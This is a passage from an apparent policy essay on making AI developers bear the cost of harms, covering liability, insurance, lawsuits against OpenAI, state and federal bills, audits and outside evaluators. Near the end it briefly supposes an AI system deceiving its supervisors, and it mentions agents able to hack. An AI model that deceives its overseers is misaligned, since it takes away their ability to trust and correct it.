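A jury would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never occurred. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, suggests that it should choose a figure that a reasonable person with the developer's information could have reached. He thinks errors matter little if juries are as likely to guess too high as too low, since developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. Regulators have to estimate the same risk, but before anyone has seen the system fail.

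*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) is more doubtful, arguing that small harms that reliably signal large risks may be hard to find, and that developers would learn little from punitive damages about which precautions to take. Such damages might also be unconstitutional, since the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness. Weil accepts that legislatures would probably have to change these rules.

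Few lawsuits against AI developers would reach a jury. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nearly all injury suits end in a settlement or dismissal, so they seldom establish what happened or set a precedent. It also describes how fear of lawsuits in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, or even to get it.

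Weil's critics Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize research that benefits the public. His reply is less convincing if developers capture only a small part of the benefits but pay for all the harm. Geistfeld (2026) adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make insurance against injury so much more expensive that it hurts the people it is meant to protect.

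Some harms fall outside all of these rules. Nobody could sue over election interference by AI systems. If one company publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, and this leads a rival to rush out a dangerous system, the victims could sue the rival but not the company that published the model.

### Lawsuits and bills in late 2026

By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints that eight states and five groups of private plaintiffs filed on 13 and 14 October. The states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, so they do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

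Private plaintiffs have to prove that the developer is legally responsible. OpenAI argues that if Adam Raine's death can be attributed to any cause, it was at least partly his own misuse of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). A railroad could have made much the same argument about a careless brakeman. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

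Courts have decided little so far. In April 2026, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sue OpenAI separately from his mother's estate. The ruling was procedural, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, mention one settlement among the suits against AI companies. They also note that the law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts probably does not cover text written by an AI model.

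A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* that it cleared one committee on 19 October and went to another. However, the clause he quotes covers injuries to "a user", so it would help Soelberg's estate but not his mother's.

Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agents could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Murphy says that executives could go to prison, a penalty that works even if the company has no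 money left. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the president will be a Republican, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

### Insurance

An insurer can make a developer pay for a risk before anyone is hurt. As with the guard on the stamping press, a precaution such as closer monitoring of AI agents saves the developer money only if it lowers the premium.

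Insurers can reward safety only if they can recognize it. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to do so, says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). If she is right, the checklists that insurers use for hacking are a poor guide to AI safety.

Insurers also fear having to pay many claims at once. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 25. If a single fault in the model causes all of them, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but a $1 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker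 Aon, said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims (AI Central's *The coverage gap*).

Many insurers have therefore begun to exclude AI. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to do so, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. In January 2026, the organization that writes standard policy wording for most American insurers published optional exclusions for injuries and other losses arising from generative AI. Berkley's own exclusion applies to any use, development or deployment of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was reporting that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

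These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A hospital that loses coverage for AI may insist that the developer pay for the system's mistakes, which would raise the developer's internalized share. Or it may use the system anyway, leaving an injured patient with less money to claim. Some insurers sell separate AI policies (Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026)), but Kenneally says that most companies have not bought one.

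Weil wants the law to make developers buy more insurance as their systems become more dangerous. A developer could release a system only if it persuaded an insurer that the system was safe or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. However, the largest policies would be around $10 billion, enough to cover only about 1,000 deaths.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power. Victims of a serious AI accident would not have to prove fault, only the developer would be liable, and the law would cap its liability at an amount insurers could cover. Weil objects that a cap removes the developer's reason to prevent losses above it. The proposal's defence is that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays.

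*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure disasters that private companies cannot, and charge developers according to the risk. For the system in Weil's drug trial, a fair premium would be the same $2 billion, but the developer would pay it before anyone was hurt. The government would still need to know that the risk was 0.2%. It also could not compensate anyone for extinction, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also make extinction less likely if the two risks are related.

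### Audits, fines and a voluntary accord

Legislatures can also require precautions directly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the act gives victims no right to sue. Illinois SB 315 also requires independent audits from 2028. State officials would presumably enforce this requirement too. An audit would help an injured person mainly if her lawyers could use it as evidence.

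The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion. If obeying a rule costs that company $100 million, a $1.2 billion fine makes obeying cheaper on average when the chance of being fined is more than one in twelve. A $3 million fine would not make obeying cheaper even if it were certain. Victims get none of the money from fines, although they may be able to sue under separate European rules on defective products.

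In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so neither the government nor a victim can enforce it. But a company that advertised these promises and broke them might face the kind of deception claim that eight states have brought against OpenAI.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of New York, Illinois and California with federal rules (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But Lau, Frame and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to leave stricter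 state laws in place, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Under it, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, and only to prevent an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. None of the deaths in the current lawsuits would come near that threshold. The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

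That condition may not be enough to keep evaluators honest, since a company can hire someone else next year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. When they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work, the auditors reported pollution more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than whether an AI system would deceive its supervisors, but the rules about who chooses and pays the auditor would still apply.

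### A voice for the people at risk

Workers who have the power to inspect and object can prevent harm, as union coal miners seem to have done. But a safety committee at an AI company would represent its well-paid engineers. The Kenyan data labellers worked for a contractor, so they would have no seat on the committee unless the law required it.

The public is harder to represent. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, but the participants could not make the company adopt the principles. Future people need someone to speak for them. Wales has a commissioner who reviews how public bodies treat future generations and can make recommendations but cannot veto decisions. Israel's parliament created a similar office in 2001 but abandoned it within a few years, and the future people it represented could not vote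 to keep it.

Whistleblowers can make a harm easier to trace. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI cite warnings from insiders as evidence that the company should have known about the dangers. Employees will be more willing to give such warnings if the company cannot fire them for it. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 included whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

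In September, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Such an evaluator might have learned of the Medicare breach weeks before OpenAI emailed the agency. But an invited evaluator cannot stop a release, and the company can withdraw the invitation. Anthropic's draft bill would give evaluators a firmer role by requiring them to report an imminent threat to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

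In the table, "evidence" means results from other industries, since none of these instruments has a measured effect on AI safety yet.

| Instrument | Traceable injury | Slow, diffuse harm | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for actual harm | Evidence, mixed: machinery deaths fell after compensation laws, but coal deaths rose | Evidence of weakness: asbestos victims often could not collect in full | Theory: too little, because the developer cannot pay |
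| Punitive damages for near misses | Theory: stronger deterrence | Theory: little use without a plaintiff | Theory: works only if near misses are common |
| Insurance | Evidence, mixed: premiums can reward safety or the fighting of claims | Evidence of weakness: claims for disease come too late to affect premiums | Theory: needs the government above about $10 billion |
| Independent audits | Theory: could find known faults | Evidence: Indian factories polluted less when auditors were independent | Theory: depends on tests that do not yet exist |
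| Fines and power to suspend | Theory: works if the penalty exceeds the cost of obeying | Evidence: American factories cut emissions under stricter rules | Theory: works only if officials act in time |
| Voluntary accord | Theory: weak without a penalty | Theory: weak | Theory: weak if competitors can break it |
| Worker committees and whistleblowers | Evidence: fewer deaths in union mines | Some evidence: union records helped to trace asbestos deaths | Theory: insiders may see the danger first |
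| Spokespeople for the public and future people | Theory: little added | Theory: depends on real power | Theory: depends on real power |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Theory: faster disclosure | Theory: little use for harms outside the laboratory | Theory: could warn, but not stop a release |
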